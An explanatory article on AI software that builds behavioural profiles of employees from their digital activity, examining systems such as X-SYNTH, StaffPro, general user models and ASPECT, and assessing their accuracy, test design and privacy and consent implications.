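# AI profiling of employees' digital activity: privacy, consent and trust

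## What behavioural profiling at work is

Behavioural profiling at work is the use of software to model an individual employee from their activity on work systems, and to draw conclusions from that model. The software uses ordinary office activity, such as emails, chat messages, documents, searches and the text on the screen. Employers have monitored such activity for decades, mostly by logging single events or checking them against fixed rules. Profiling software compares what a worker does today with what the same worker did over the past days or months. It can use the comparison to draw conclusions that the worker never stated, for example that they are unhappy, are about to resign or have become a security risk.

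### One working day, recorded three ways

*X-SYNTH* (Raghavan, Nychis and Murty, 2026), a paper from the software company Workfabric AI, lists five events from one seller's day on 13 March 2026. At 07:45 the seller read an email from a colleague, D. Kim, who asked whether to gather background before a call with a customer, Acme Corp. At 08:10 the seller opened a 31-day-old support ticket, still without an owner, about slow data delivery to Acme. At 08:33 the seller opened Acme's contract and spent nine minutes on section 7 and two on section 8. At 14:02 the seller began a 44-minute video meeting with Kim and two outsiders. At 15:10 the seller read a chat message in which Kim mentioned RiverFlow, a rival supplier, and wrote that the matter was waiting with the seller's manager.

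If the employer ran a keyword filter over this day's messages, with a list of suspicious phrases such as "guaranteed return", the filter would store nothing, because none of the messages contains a listed phrase. If "RiverFlow" were on the list, the filter would raise one alert, at 15:10, containing that message but none of the surrounding conversation. RTInsights' *Using AI to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Compliance* points out that keyword filters miss phrases that aren't on their lists. A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, describes filters that raise alerts on isolated words even when the surrounding conversation is plainly harmless.

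An activity timer would record the seller's work as a percentage. Hubstaff's *Activity & tracking*, a help page from a vendor of time-tracking software, explains that the software marks each second as active if the worker touched the mouse or keyboard, then divides the active seconds by the 600 seconds in a ten-minute block. If the seller scrolled for 30 seconds during the first ten minutes with the contract, the timer would show 5%. The meeting could be logged as idle time, because by default the software counts 20 minutes without input as idle. Depending on the employer's settings, it then either offers to remove that time from the log or discards it automatically. The percentage contains no information about the contract or the customer, and Hubstaff does not store which keys a worker presses. The company warns that a worker at 25% and a worker at 75% may both be productive.

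The profiling software in the paper drew on ten fragments from four days. On 10 March the seller read a chat thread that mentioned RiverFlow's presence at the customer. On 11 March the seller ran a report showing that the customer had no licence for a streaming product, and on 12 March looked up prices and opened the same contract. From these fragments the software concluded that the seller had identified a possible sale, that a rival was competing for it, and that the seller had not yet filed it in the company's sales system. It recommended filing the sale, which is a useful reminder for the seller, but a manager reading the same output sees a report of work an employee has not done.

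### The terms

The five events are a short excerpt from an *interaction stream*, the time-ordered record of what a worker does on work systems. In the data that Raghavan and colleagues used, each entry contains the worker's identifier, the application, the time, the action, its duration and the text on the screen. One worker generates about 1,000 entries a day. An employer may already have much of this data without buying a surveillance product. *WFH*, an investigation by Privacy International with students at University College London, found features in Microsoft's Office 365 that can give employers access to all communications and activity on Microsoft services without employees' knowledge.

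The data collected can also include workers' exchanges with AI assistants. According to Microsoft documentation cited in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), compliance software audits every interaction with the Copilot assistant and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the worker's mailbox. Illingworth adds that there is still no proven case of an employer reading what someone typed into such a tool and disciplining them for it.

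An entry can hold content, metadata or both. *Content* is the words or images of a communication. *Metadata* is data about the communication, such as who took part, when, for how long and how often. In the 07:45 email, Kim's question is content, while the sender, the recipient and the hour are metadata. Nobody recorded or transcribed the video meeting, so it left only metadata, but the four attendees and 44 minutes are enough to show that the seller was spending time on Acme Corp. Software that captures on-screen text weakens the distinction because it collects the words of every document and message a worker opens, including those other people wrote.

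A *baseline* is what the system has computed as normal for a given worker. Microsoft's security product Sentinel uses baselines to flag a user who connects from a country for the first time in 90 days, opens an application for the first time in 180, or does something uncommon compared with their past ten days. It also compares the user with their peers and the whole organisation, and gives the activity an anomaly score from 0 to 10. A high score means the activity is unusual but not necessarily wrong. Someone who has just changed jobs inside the company will open new applications and folders, as will someone collecting files to take to a competitor. A baseline can also show that a worker has stopped doing something. Raghavan and colleagues give the example of a developer who stops looking at security reviews, which stands out only because that person used to handle them.

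An *inference* is a conclusion about a worker that the worker never stated. In a fairly modest example, *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) uses language models to estimate from Slack messages what each member of an organisation knows about, and compares the estimates with the members' ratings of themselves. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) goes further and infers character. It has a model score each item of a psychometric questionnaire using evidence from a person's workplace communication, and attaches the evidence so that the person can check it. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), a study that simulates email traffic, contains instructions for a model to describe an employee from their emails. Some of the instructions cover things that can be counted, such as how promptly the employee replies and whom they regularly deal with. Others, under the heading "Potential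 Motivations or Concerns", tell the model to note career ambition and recurring complaints, and nothing in the instructions stops it from doing so on thin evidence. All three are research prototypes.

A *behavioural profile* is a stored model of one worker that software computes from the interaction stream. An employer uses it to describe, compare or predict that worker's behaviour. A *rolling profile* is one that the software continually recomputes from the most recent days of data, as X-SYNTH does.

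Two similar practices fall outside the definition. The first is software that reports only on groups. According to 9to5Mac's *AI monitoring employees for 'thought crimes' in apps like Slack and Zoom*, the chief executive of Aware, which analyses workplace messages, told CNBC that clients would see, without names, how groups such as workers over 40 in one region feel about a new policy. The second is a manager using an AI assistant to query the company's chat archive, which can produce an inference without a stored model of anyone. This comes very close to profiling when the question names a person.

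### How profiling differs from conventional monitoring

*Conventional monitoring* means recording events or checking them against fixed rules. Examples include keyword filters, login records, screenshots and idle timers. *Monitoring software*, which critics call "bossware", covers both kinds of product.

| | Conventional monitoring | Behavioural profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An event, such as a message, a login or ten minutes of typing | A person |
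| Standard | A fixed rule, the same for everyone | The worker's own past, often alongside that of peers |
| Time span | The moment of the event, or one reporting period | A moving window of days or months |
| Output | A record or an alert | A conclusion, such as a score, a rating or a description |
| Questions | Fixed in advance | Often open, so that someone can ask them later |

The last of these differences changes a worker's position the most. A worker who knows a filter's rules can work out roughly what it will catch, but can't do the same for a question no one has thought of yet. Fast Company's *Your boss's AI may already be reading your Slack messages* reports that Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, which owns Slack, said on a podcast that he asks Slack's AI assistant what his employees are upset about. The employees had written their messages to one another for other reasons.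 A Salesforce representative later told Business Insider that Benioff meant public, company-wide channels, and Slack states that its AI features draw only on data the person asking can already open. Those limits restrict which messages the assistant can reach, but not what people can ask about them.

*Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) proposes a more ambitious form of profiling that would create a simulated replica of each consenting employee. The replicas could draw on personnel records and psychometric tests. Company leaders could test a reorganisation on them and query them "at will".

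Not all real products fit in one column. Sentinel compares people with their own past, but its questions come from a fixed list. Hubstaff's timer is a very conventional form of monitoring, but managers who follow the company's advice also do a crude form of profiling by hand. Hubstaff advises them to learn how much idle time is normal for each person and to look into idle time that departs from "their own baseline", conflicts with the person's role or coincides with a drop in output.

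### From punch clocks to language models

FM magazine's *How AI is changing the way companies watch workers* traces workplace monitoring from the punch clocks of the late 1880s to the databases and time-tracking software of the 1980s. By the 2000s, software that captured keystrokes and screenshots was widespread. Message monitoring developed separately, using keyword lists, Boolean logic and rules about which words appear near each other. According to RTInsights, it has barely changed in ten years.

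Personal baselines entered workplace profiling through computer security. Security teams use user and entity behaviour analytics, which Microsoft describes as building baseline profiles of users, machines and applications over time and across peer groups. Microsoft Sentinel's inputs are structured, machine-generated records such as sign-ins, permission changes and newly started programs. Most of what office workers produce is prose, which the older tools handled badly.

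Language models changed that. FM magazine reports that they have made it easier for companies to look for patterns in "reams of internal messages", and that algorithms then combine the results with other data into portraits of each employee, which may cover likes and dislikes, professional networks, stress and the likelihood of burnout. In an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, called such portraits "dossiers". GARP, a professional association for risk managers, also says language models can review huge amounts of information, including corporate communications. That claim about volume is easy to accept. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) makes the bolder claim that AI can now read emotion and intent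 in workplace chat. A model can return an answer about someone's emotions, but separate evidence is needed to show that the answer is correct.

### Five purposes

Employers and vendors build profiles, or collect the streams behind them, for five main purposes.

- Security. The software looks for accounts that an outsider has taken over and for malicious insiders, which Microsoft treats as one task, since in both cases an account starts to behave unlike itself.
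- Productivity scoring. Monitoring productivity, performance and efficiency is the primary aim of digital surveillance at work, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Much of this is still conventional counting: a New York Times investigation in 2022 found that eight of the ten largest private US employers tracked the productivity of individual workers, as Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* recalls.
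- Gauging staff opinion. Software scores the tone of chat and email, alongside surveys or in place of them. Anna Tavis of New York University told Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, that such data will replace much of what surveys do, because a survey is a single, noisy snapshot. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, disagrees: message patterns cannot explain themselves, so that if staff turnover rises from 8% to 10%, an employer still has to ask people why.
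- Giving AI agents context. An assistant that drafts a worker's emails or finds sales leads does better with a record of how that worker operates. Microsoft (2025) describes a layer of its Copilot assistant that combines emails, files, meetings and chats with a memory of the user's style, preferences, habits and workflows. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes staff under growing pressure to communicate in a form that AI can harvest.
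- Training AI models. Here the worker's activity serves as example material. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, describes clicks, keystrokes and screenshots as raw material for systems that are meant to take over the work. This purpose requires the interaction stream but not necessarily a profile, because the developer wants to know how people do the task and may have no interest in who did it.

Employers also monitor workers for safety and health reasons, according to stakeholders in GAO's *Digital Surveillance of Workers*. This monitoring often uses wearable sensors rather than emails and documents.

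One interaction stream can serve all five purposes, which makes it easy for an employer to use data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. This is called *function creep*. For example, the record that lets an AI agent find the Acme Corp sale also shows how long the seller spent on each section of a contract. Function creep is older than language models. According to FM magazine, Barclays installed desk sensors that it first described as an anonymous way to measure the use of office space, then reportedly began using them to track individual employees.

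## How a rolling profile is built from a worker's activity

X-SYNTH, the software that found the unfiled Acme Corp sale, answers questions about work by analysing what people have been doing on their computers. It first works out whose activity the question concerns. For each of those people, it chooses a way of reading their interaction stream and ranks the documents and messages they handled accordingly. A language model then writes the answer from the top-ranked items. Unlike an ordinary search engine's ranking, X-SYNTH's depends on a rolling profile of each worker. Raghavan and colleagues published the design in May 2026, with equations and a test on real sales staff.

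### From events to a profile

The interaction stream is too large to give to a language model in full. One entry can run to 1,600 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so a worker's 1,000 or so daily entries can total up to 1.6 million tokens. Over four days in March 2026, one seller's daily volume ranged from 120,000 to 2.5 million tokens. Raghavan and colleagues argue that processing the whole stream for every question would cost too much and would often exceed what a model can take in at once. The software therefore uses the profile to select a small part of the stream.

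The profile is built from what the paper calls "digital human attention": how long a worker stays on something (the *dwell time*), how often they come back to it and in what order they move between things. The idea comes from research on web search, where clicks and dwell time help to show which results people found useful. Dwell time is only a rough measure of attention, though. If the seller kept section 7 of the Acme contract open for nine minutes, the log entry would be the same whether they read it the whole time or read it for two minutes and then took a phone call.

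From these records X-SYNTH computes its rolling profile, a list of numbers called a "Digital Twin Signature". The signature has five parts:

- *Domain attention* is how the worker's attention divides among areas of work, such as security or a particular group of customers.
- *Behavioural rhythm* covers typical dwell times, how often the worker returns to things, and how they switch between them.
- The *baseline* is computed separately for each area of work, over a longer period.
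- The *responsibility profile* is the software's estimate of which areas the worker is in charge of. It comes from their activity and not from their job title.
- *Divergence* is how far the worker's recent attention has moved from their longer-term pattern.

The responsibility profile is an inference about the worker that the software makes before anyone asks a question. Unlike an organisation chart, it can show that someone has quietly taken over a customer from a colleague. But it can miss responsibilities that leave few traces on a screen, such as those a worker handles mostly by phone or in person.

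A personal baseline is useful only if a worker's habits are reasonably regular. Raghavan and colleagues cite field research that found work rhythms to be structured and predictable. They also cite a 2004 study by Victor González and Gloria Mark, which found that information workers juggle about ten areas of work and switch between them every twelve minutes on average. The second finding gives some reason for caution, because someone with ten areas of work will often have a week unlike the previous one just from working on a different area.

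### A worked example of divergence

To measure divergence, X-SYNTH compares the worker's last 5 days with their last 14, using a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *r* is the share of recent attention that goes to one domain and *b* is that domain's share over the longer period, the formula is:

D = Σ *r* ln(*r* / *b*)

The sum runs over all the domains. The result is zero if the worker's attention has not changed, and it grows as the two patterns become more different. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

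In an invented example, an employee's work falls into three domains. Over the last 14 days, 50% of their attention went to customer accounts, 30% to team communication and 20% to internal documents. Over the last 5 days, the split was 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Domain | 14 days (*b*) | Last 5 days (*r*) | *r* ln(*r* / *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.153 |
| Team communication | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
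| Internal documents | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.277 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.124 |

The divergence is about 0.124 nats. If the 14 days include the last 5 and each day counts equally, the highest possible value is ln(14/5), or about 1.03 nats, which an employee would reach by dropping all their previous work for something completely new. The change is modest on this scale, but the employee's attention shifted fairly sharply between the first nine days and the last five. To produce the 14-day average, they must have spent about 61% of their attention on customers in the first nine days and only 9% on internal documents.

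At least three explanations fit the shares of 30%, 30% and 40% and the divergence of 0.124. The employee's manager may have asked them to write a guide for new staff, so they are reading old project files and spending less time with customers. They may be looking for another job, so they are reading the same files to list their achievements on a CV and checking the rules on notice periods. Or they may be ill, and have handed some customer calls to a colleague, taken on quieter desk work and looked up the sick-leave policy.

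Refining the formula cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its inputs are the same in each case. The software would have to examine the content of the employee's messages and documents, where it might find the manager's request, a draft CV or a doctor's appointment. An employer that wants to explain a change in the numbers therefore has a reason to collect more private material than it needed to detect the change, though it could also ask the employee.

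### One question, three developers

When someone asks X-SYNTH a question, the software first looks for names in it. A question about "John" or "the security team" limits the search to those people. If the question names nobody, the search covers every worker in the system.

For each worker, the software then weighs up seven ways of judging which items in the stream matter. Raghavan and colleagues call them attention filters.

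| Filter | What makes an item important | What it might pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | The worker spent a long time on it | A contract clause that a seller studied for nine minutes |
| Inverse | The worker should have looked at it and did not | An unopened safety warning |
| Differential | The worker's attention to it departs from their own baseline | A weekly report that its usual reader has stopped opening |
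| Recurrent | The worker keeps coming back to it | A price list opened six times in a day |
| Comparative | The worker switches quickly between it and something similar | Two suppliers' quotes |
| Sequential | The worker handled it out of the usual order | An invoice approved before anyone checked the delivery |
| Collective | A group concentrates on it, or one member stands apart from the group | A customer complaint that the whole team is reading |

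A small neural network chooses among the filters:

m(q, u) = softmax(f([q; DTS]))

*q* is the question, converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and DTS is the Digital Twin Signature of worker *u*. The square brackets join the two lists into one. The network *f* turns the combined list into seven scores, one for each filter. The softmax function converts the scores into seven positive shares that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In practice, one or two shares make up most of the total. Because the worker's profile is part of the input, the same question can produce different shares for different people.

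In the paper's example, a manager asks about a software team, "Is the team on top of the security vulnerabilities flagged this sprint?" (A sprint is a short, fixed work period, often two weeks.) One developer owns the security tools and regularly reads vulnerability reports. For this person, the software uses the Proportional filter, which treats whatever they spent the most time on as the best evidence. A second developer used to own security reviews but has looked at far less security material this sprint, so the software uses the Differential filter, which treats the drop as evidence. A third developer rarely deals with security, so the software uses the Inverse filter, which treats the lack of activity as evidence.

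The reasoning about the developer who used to be responsible for the reviews is easy to defend. If that person has stopped doing them and nobody has taken over, a manager would want to know. A search for the word "vulnerability" would never find documents that somebody didn't open.

The case of the developer who rarely touches security is much weaker. The Inverse filter is meant for items that *should* have received attention, but nothing in this developer's profile suggests that security was their job, since their baseline and inferred responsibility for it are both close to zero. The expectation has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the question being about the whole team, but the paper does not explain where. A manager could get an answer that lists someone as having neglected work that nobody gave them.

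This example also differs from how Raghavan and colleagues trained the system. In the first phase, fixed rules pick the filter from the wording of the question alone. The researchers write that these rules handle the majority of questions and do not use the profile, so for most questions every worker gets the same filter. Experts label only the ambiguous cases, and the neural network learns from those labels. The three developers would get different filters only if their manager's question counted as ambiguous. The worker's own activity still affects the ranking, since a filter such as Differential needs a personal baseline to work.

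### From the ranking to an answer

Once X-SYNTH has its mix of filters, it gives each document or message an attention score, which is the average of its scores under the seven filters, weighted by each filter's share of the mix. It separately scores how relevant the content is to the question, then multiplies the two scores to get the final weight.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the selector gives 0.8 to the Differential filter and 0.2 to the Inverse filter for the developer who stopped doing reviews. An unopened vulnerability report scores 0.9 under Differential and 0.6 under Inverse, so its attention score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. If its content relevance is 0.9, its final weight is 0.84 × 0.9, or about 0.76. The same developer has also started checking the holiday rota much more than usual, which gives the rota an attention score of 0.84 too. But the rota has almost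 nothing to do with security, so its content relevance is only 0.05. Its final weight is therefore about 0.04, and it drops out of the answer.

Multiplication therefore keeps private activity out of an answer only when the question is unrelated to that activity. If a manager asks which developers seem likely to leave, the holiday rota becomes relevant and its weight goes up.

The language model that writes the answer receives the highest-ranked items with notes on why the software selected each one. These notes make the answer easier to check, since a reader can see that a report appears because a developer did not open it. The user can then rate the answer as satisfactory or not. If the answer was poor, the software estimates whether the choice of filter, the retrieval or the writing caused the problem, and retrains the selector only when the cause was probably the filter. Only the person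 who asked gives a rating, and the published design has no step in which the third developer can reply that security was never their job.

### The sales test

Raghavan and colleagues tested the system on records from five people in sales roles at a large, unnamed American company. The records cover 25 working days for each person, or about 200 million tokens in total. The task was to spot a possible sale before the seller entered it in the company's sales system.

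The test used 210 occasions on which a seller had filed a new opportunity. The software was given the activity that came before each filing, with the filing itself deleted, to see whether it would propose the same opportunity. Another 92 cases, in which a seller had done routine work and filed nothing, brought the total to 302. A program judged whether a proposed opportunity matched the real one by comparing their meanings numerically, and people checked the borderline cases.

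This design saves labelling work, because the sellers had already supplied the right answers in the course of their jobs. But the test is somewhat easier than real use. Its input included only activity that "plausibly informed" the opportunity, whereas a deployed system would have to find that activity among everything else the seller did. The test also counts a lead as real only if the seller filed it. Finding a good opportunity that the seller had overlooked is the most valuable thing the software could do, but the test would record it as a false lead.

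The authors ran two language models, each with and without X-SYNTH. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| System | True leads found, of 210 | Leads missed | False leads | False leads as a share of all leads proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0 | 210 | 40 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini with X-SYNTH | 120 | 90 | 6 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 20 | 190 | 50 | 71% |
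| Claude Opus 4.6 with X-SYNTH | 130 | 80 | 30 | 19% |

With X-SYNTH, Claude Opus 4.6 found 130 of the 210 real leads, up from 20 without it. GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller and cheaper model, found none on its own and 120 with X-SYNTH, along with only six false leads. A company can therefore get most of the benefit without an expensive model, which is a strong argument for the tool. Even the best combination missed 80 leads, or 38%.

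Raghavan and colleagues report that X-SYNTH cut the false-lead rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 90.5% to 18.8%, but the 90.5% is wrong. The 18.8% is the share of proposed leads that were false (30 of 160). The same share for the model alone is 71% (50 of 70). The 90.5% matches the share of real leads that the model missed (190 of 210). They also write that only one in ten of the leads proposed by the model alone was real, but their counts give 20 of 70, or nearly three in ten.

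The result is different again under the paper's written definition of the false-lead rate, which is the share of all *instances* in which the system proposes a lead that doesn't match a real filing. If each false lead belongs to a separate instance, the rate falls from 17% (50 of 302) to 10% (30 of 302). X-SYNTH does better on every version, but the improvement is smaller than the one in the paper's summary.

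### What the profile contributed

A bigger problem for profiling is that the test does not isolate the profile's effect. The paper compares X-SYNTH only with unaided language models, not with a version of X-SYNTH without the profile or with an ordinary search tool on the same records. The improvement could come from the profile, better search or access to more history.

In the Acme Corp example, the unaided model received only the five events of 13 March and proposed nothing for Acme, while X-SYNTH had four days to draw on. Eight of the ten fragments that X-SYNTH used came from the three earlier days, so the unaided model lacked most of the data that X-SYNTH used. Raghavan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the unaided model failed because it had no way to choose the right period, not because it lacked data. A fair comparison would have given both systems all four days.

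In another example, a seller received an email with the subject line "Create FZ for PO". Claude Opus 4.6 could not interpret "FZ" and proposed no lead. X-SYNTH inferred from 47 of the seller's earlier interactions that it stood for "Formal Zone", the company's term for a new opportunity record, and recommended filing one. The paper credits the Digital Twin Signature with storing this kind of vocabulary. But it defines the signature as attention, rhythm, baseline, responsibility and divergence, none of which would store the meaning of an abbreviation. The software must have found the meaning in the text of the old messages. A search for "FZ" in the seller's mailbox or a company glossary might have found it too.

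The published results don't establish whether most of the gain comes from searching a longer history or from the profile. If it comes from the longer history, an employer could have nearly all of the benefit without keeping a behavioural profile of anyone, but if it comes from the profile, there is a trade-off between usefulness and privacy.

### Who built it, and for whom

All three authors work for Workfabric AI, which sells a platform called ContextFabric. X-SYNTH is closely connected to that platform, and in one of the paper's illustrations X-SYNTH's answer carries the label "ContextFabric output". In August 2025 Cognizant (2025), a large IT services company, announced that it would deploy 1,000 engineers over the following year to build AI agents for its clients using ContextFabric. The announcement quotes Rohan Murty, one of the paper's authors, as Workfabric's chief executive. Workfabric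 therefore gains if the paper reports a large improvement over unaided models, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to run the missing comparisons.

The paper's only sentence on privacy says that the researchers anonymised all participant data before analysis, in line with agreements on handling company data. The paper does not mention whether the five sellers agreed to take part, or whether the colleagues and customers whose messages appeared on their screens knew about the study. Anonymising the data protects the sellers from being identified by readers, but it would do little for them in everyday use, because the software has to link each baseline and each reminder, such as the one about the Acme sale, to a particular seller.

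Workfabric is a spinoff from Soroco, whose product Scout records how teams use their applications, according to Soroco's *Authored by CXOs for CXOs*. In the applications that an administrator selects, Scout logs the pages a worker visits, the fields they click and what they type, and by default keeps the data for 12 months, according to Soroco's *Scout Privacy Policy*. But Soroco promises in *Empathy at the core. Privacy at the forefront* that its analysis is always about team performance and "does not single out individuals". X-SYNTH does single out individuals, because its central idea is that each person needs their own baseline. Scout and X-SYNTH are separate products, so Soroco's promises are not evidence of how the sellers' data was collected. They do show that a company can collect a detailed interaction stream and still choose to report only on groups.

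A technical paper like this one is good evidence that software can record a worker's screen activity for weeks, compress it into a profile and use the records to anticipate what the worker will do, at least for five sellers and one kind of task. No benchmark can show how employers will use such software, because the employer decides who may query it and what happens to the answers.

### Profiles from feedback

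A profile can be built without recording everything on a worker's screen. *StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) describes a system that assigns employees to projects and continually updates its estimates of their skills and preferences. The system draws on performance reviews, colleagues' comments, workers' self-assessments and their replies to task offers.

A language model reads each piece of feedback and extracts ratings, such as "Intermediate" for a worker's supply-chain skills. The system turns the ratings into numbers and averages them, giving more weight to recent ones. If a rating's weight is multiplied by 0.9 at each time step (an invented figure), a rating from ten steps ago counts about 35% as much as one from today. For skills, supervisors can also decide how much each person's opinion counts. The system links every rating to the original comment, so a person can find and correct mistakes.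 X-SYNTH's neural network is harder to check, although the notes attached to its evidence help.

Maritan tested the system on 20 simulated workers, with a language model writing their feedback. The estimates improved over time but never became fully accurate, because the simulated colleagues had lasting biases about one another. Averaging removes random errors, but not a bias that a colleague repeats in every review. The error fell sharply when Maritan switched the biases off after 1,000 time steps, which a real employer can't do.

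The simulation also assumes that workers tell the truth about their preferences. Real workers may not, particularly if they know that when they turn down a task, StaffPro stores the reason, uses it to update their profile, and can show supervisors how refusals affected the schedule. Someone who dislikes a client might well accept the task and keep quiet. Maritan suggests that a later version could help workers by estimating their stress, a sensitive inference, and reducing their workload accordingly.

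### Profiles in plain language

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a "general user model", a profile made up of plain English statements about a person. The software takes screenshots as the person types and clicks. One AI model transcribes them, and another writes statements about what the person is doing, knows or wants. Each statement has a confidence score, a score for how quickly it will go out of date, and an explanation of the evidence. As new screenshots arrive, the software looks up related statements and revises them.

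One revision shows how merging observations can produce a stronger conclusion. The software had noted, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then noted, with the same confidence, that the user had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It merged the two into a statement that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. The paper's first author readily admits to the habit, but in a personnel file the merged statement would be a criticism of the employee's concentration, marked with the highest possible confidence.

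In the main test, 18 people let the software read their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They marked 76% as correct, including all those with the highest confidence. To check whether the confidence scores were realistic, Shaikh and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct statement, 0 for a wrong one). The software scored 0.17, which is better than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 50%, since lower scores are better.

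Unlike the X-SYNTH team, these researchers also tested simpler versions of their system. A version that read each email without any memory of earlier ones was correct 74% of the time, not significantly different from the full system's 76%, so for this kind of profile, a long memory did not make individual statements noticeably more accurate. However, participants preferred the full system's statements, and its confidence scores were far more realistic than those of a version that revised statements without searching its full memory, which scored 0.36 on that measure.

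Some of the mistakes would matter at work. One participant found statements about their interests that came from a phishing email they had received. If an employer kept such a profile, anyone who could email an employee could alter it.

The researchers then had the software monitor five people's screens for five days. Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than if the software had assigned 50% confidence to every statement, mainly because it gave true statements too little confidence. The statements participants marked correct included "P4 is unhappy with their job". All five participants knew the researchers directly or through someone else, and they may have judged the statements more leniently than strangers would, so the 79% is best read as a sign of what is possible.

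*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) moves from describing people to predicting what they will do next. Its software, LongNAP, bases these predictions on a person's full computer history. In tests on 20 users and 1,800 hours of screen time, it clearly beat the alternatives when trained on the individual user, but it carried over only modestly to people it had not seen before. This supports Workfabric's view that a person's own history holds information that general data lacks. It also means that a developer can't easily replace an individual's record with other people's data.

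Shaikh and colleagues designed their model to belong to the person it describes, who can read, edit and delete its statements. A separate check tries to block material the user would not want recorded, such as a bank password. They name surveillance as a risk and strongly recommend keeping the model on the user's own computer or private servers. Even so, one participant told them, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." A worker may not have that choice, because the employer usually decides what to install on a work laptop.

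## How accurate the inferences are

The measured accuracy of an inference about a worker depends on what researchers compare it with. They can ask the worker whether a statement sounds right, as Shaikh and colleagues did. A stricter method is to have the worker and the software fill in the same questionnaire separately. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, which Ruoxi Shang of the University of Washington and three Microsoft Research co-authors published in March 2026, applies this method to private messages from a real workplace. Most tests of such software instead use public posts, invented companies or old email archives.

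### Twenty employees and a 92-item questionnaire

Shang and colleagues recruited 20 employees of one large organisation, from interns to senior staff. Each employee exported 90 days of chats and meeting transcripts. The questionnaire, the Communication Styles Inventory, has 92 statements such as "I often take the lead in a conversation", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements combine into 23 narrow traits, such as humour, and six broad dimensions, such as expressiveness. ASPECT rated each employee on all 92 statements, using examples from their messages. The employees also rated themselves, which gave 1,840 pairs of ratings.

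The software and the employee chose the same number in 24% of the pairs, and the average gap was 1.39 points, which is large on a scale from 1 to 5. If the employees had spread their ratings evenly across the scale, a program that always answered 3 would have missed by 1.2 points on average. Still, ASPECT's ratings agreed with the employees' better than chance would predict, with a weighted kappa of 0.34. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses.

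ASPECT was better at finding one person's relative highs and lows. The correlation between an employee's ratings and the software's averaged 0.39 across the 92 statements and 0.72 across the six dimensions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But some of this agreement may have little to do with the individual. Most people rate themselves higher for listening well than for humiliating someone in front of a crowd, so a generic profile of a polite office worker would also match most employees fairly well. Comparing each employee's profile with a colleague's answers would show how much of the 0.39 is specific to that employee.

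### Comparing colleagues

Employers usually compare employees with each other when making decisions about promotions, layoffs and security risks. They seldom need to know whether someone is more talkative than precise. A profile can correctly identify each person's strongest and weakest traits and still get the comparisons between employees wrong.

Suppose Ana gives herself 3 for expressiveness, 4 for preciseness and 1 for aggressiveness, while Ben gives himself 4, 5 and 2. The software gives Ana 4, 5 and 2, and Ben 3, 4 and 1. Preciseness is still highest and aggressiveness lowest for both, and each person's scores have all shifted by the same amount, so the within-person correlation is a perfect 1 for each of them. Yet the software rates Ana higher than Ben on all three dimensions, the reverse of how they rated themselves.

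The table shows how well ASPECT ranked the 20 employees on each dimension. The last column estimates how often the software would put two randomly chosen colleagues in the same order as their self-ratings do. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. The estimates are calculated from the correlations and assume that scores follow a bell curve.

| Dimension | Software's average bias, in points | Correlation between people | Pairs in the right order |
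|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | +0.99 | 0.48 | 67% |
| Verbal aggressiveness | −0.40 | 0.39 | 63% |
| Questioningness | +0.23 | 0.26 | 59% |
| Emotionality | −0.05 | 0.20 | 57% |
| Preciseness | +1.69 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Impression manipulativeness | −0.47 | −0.03 | 49% |

These figures are rough because they come from only 20 people. The highest of them is 0.48, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.76. Correlations for the narrow traits were often close to zero. For thoughtfulness the correlation was −0.26, so employees whom the software rated as more thoughtful tended to rate themselves as less thoughtful.

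Shang and colleagues designed ASPECT to help an AI agent write in its user's own style, not to rank people, and for that purpose the profile helped a little. When participants compared three replies to an imagined work situation, they put the one written from ASPECT's profile first 42.5% of the time and one written with no personal information first 32.5% of the time.

### Flattering scores and missing evidence

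ASPECT tended to overestimate employees' desirable traits and underestimate their undesirable ones. The clearest case is preciseness, where the average error and the average bias were both 1.69 points, so ASPECT must have scored practically all 20 employees higher than they scored themselves. Shang and colleagues suggest that people edit and structure their messages at work whatever their natural habits. An employer could correct the bias by subtracting 1.69 points from everyone's preciseness score, but this would not change how employees rank.

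When ASPECT found no evidence of a trait, it assigned a default score, usually a low one. An employee with no angry messages would score 1 for "I tend to snap at people when I get annoyed", and some of the exact matches came from this rule. The rule is fairly sensible for anger, because 90 days without an outburst is evidence of a calm temper, at least at work. It makes much less sense for feelings that people hide. ASPECT underestimated how strongly employees reacted to criticism by an average of 1.80 points, and one participant explained that comments affected them emotionally but they didn't show it in writing.

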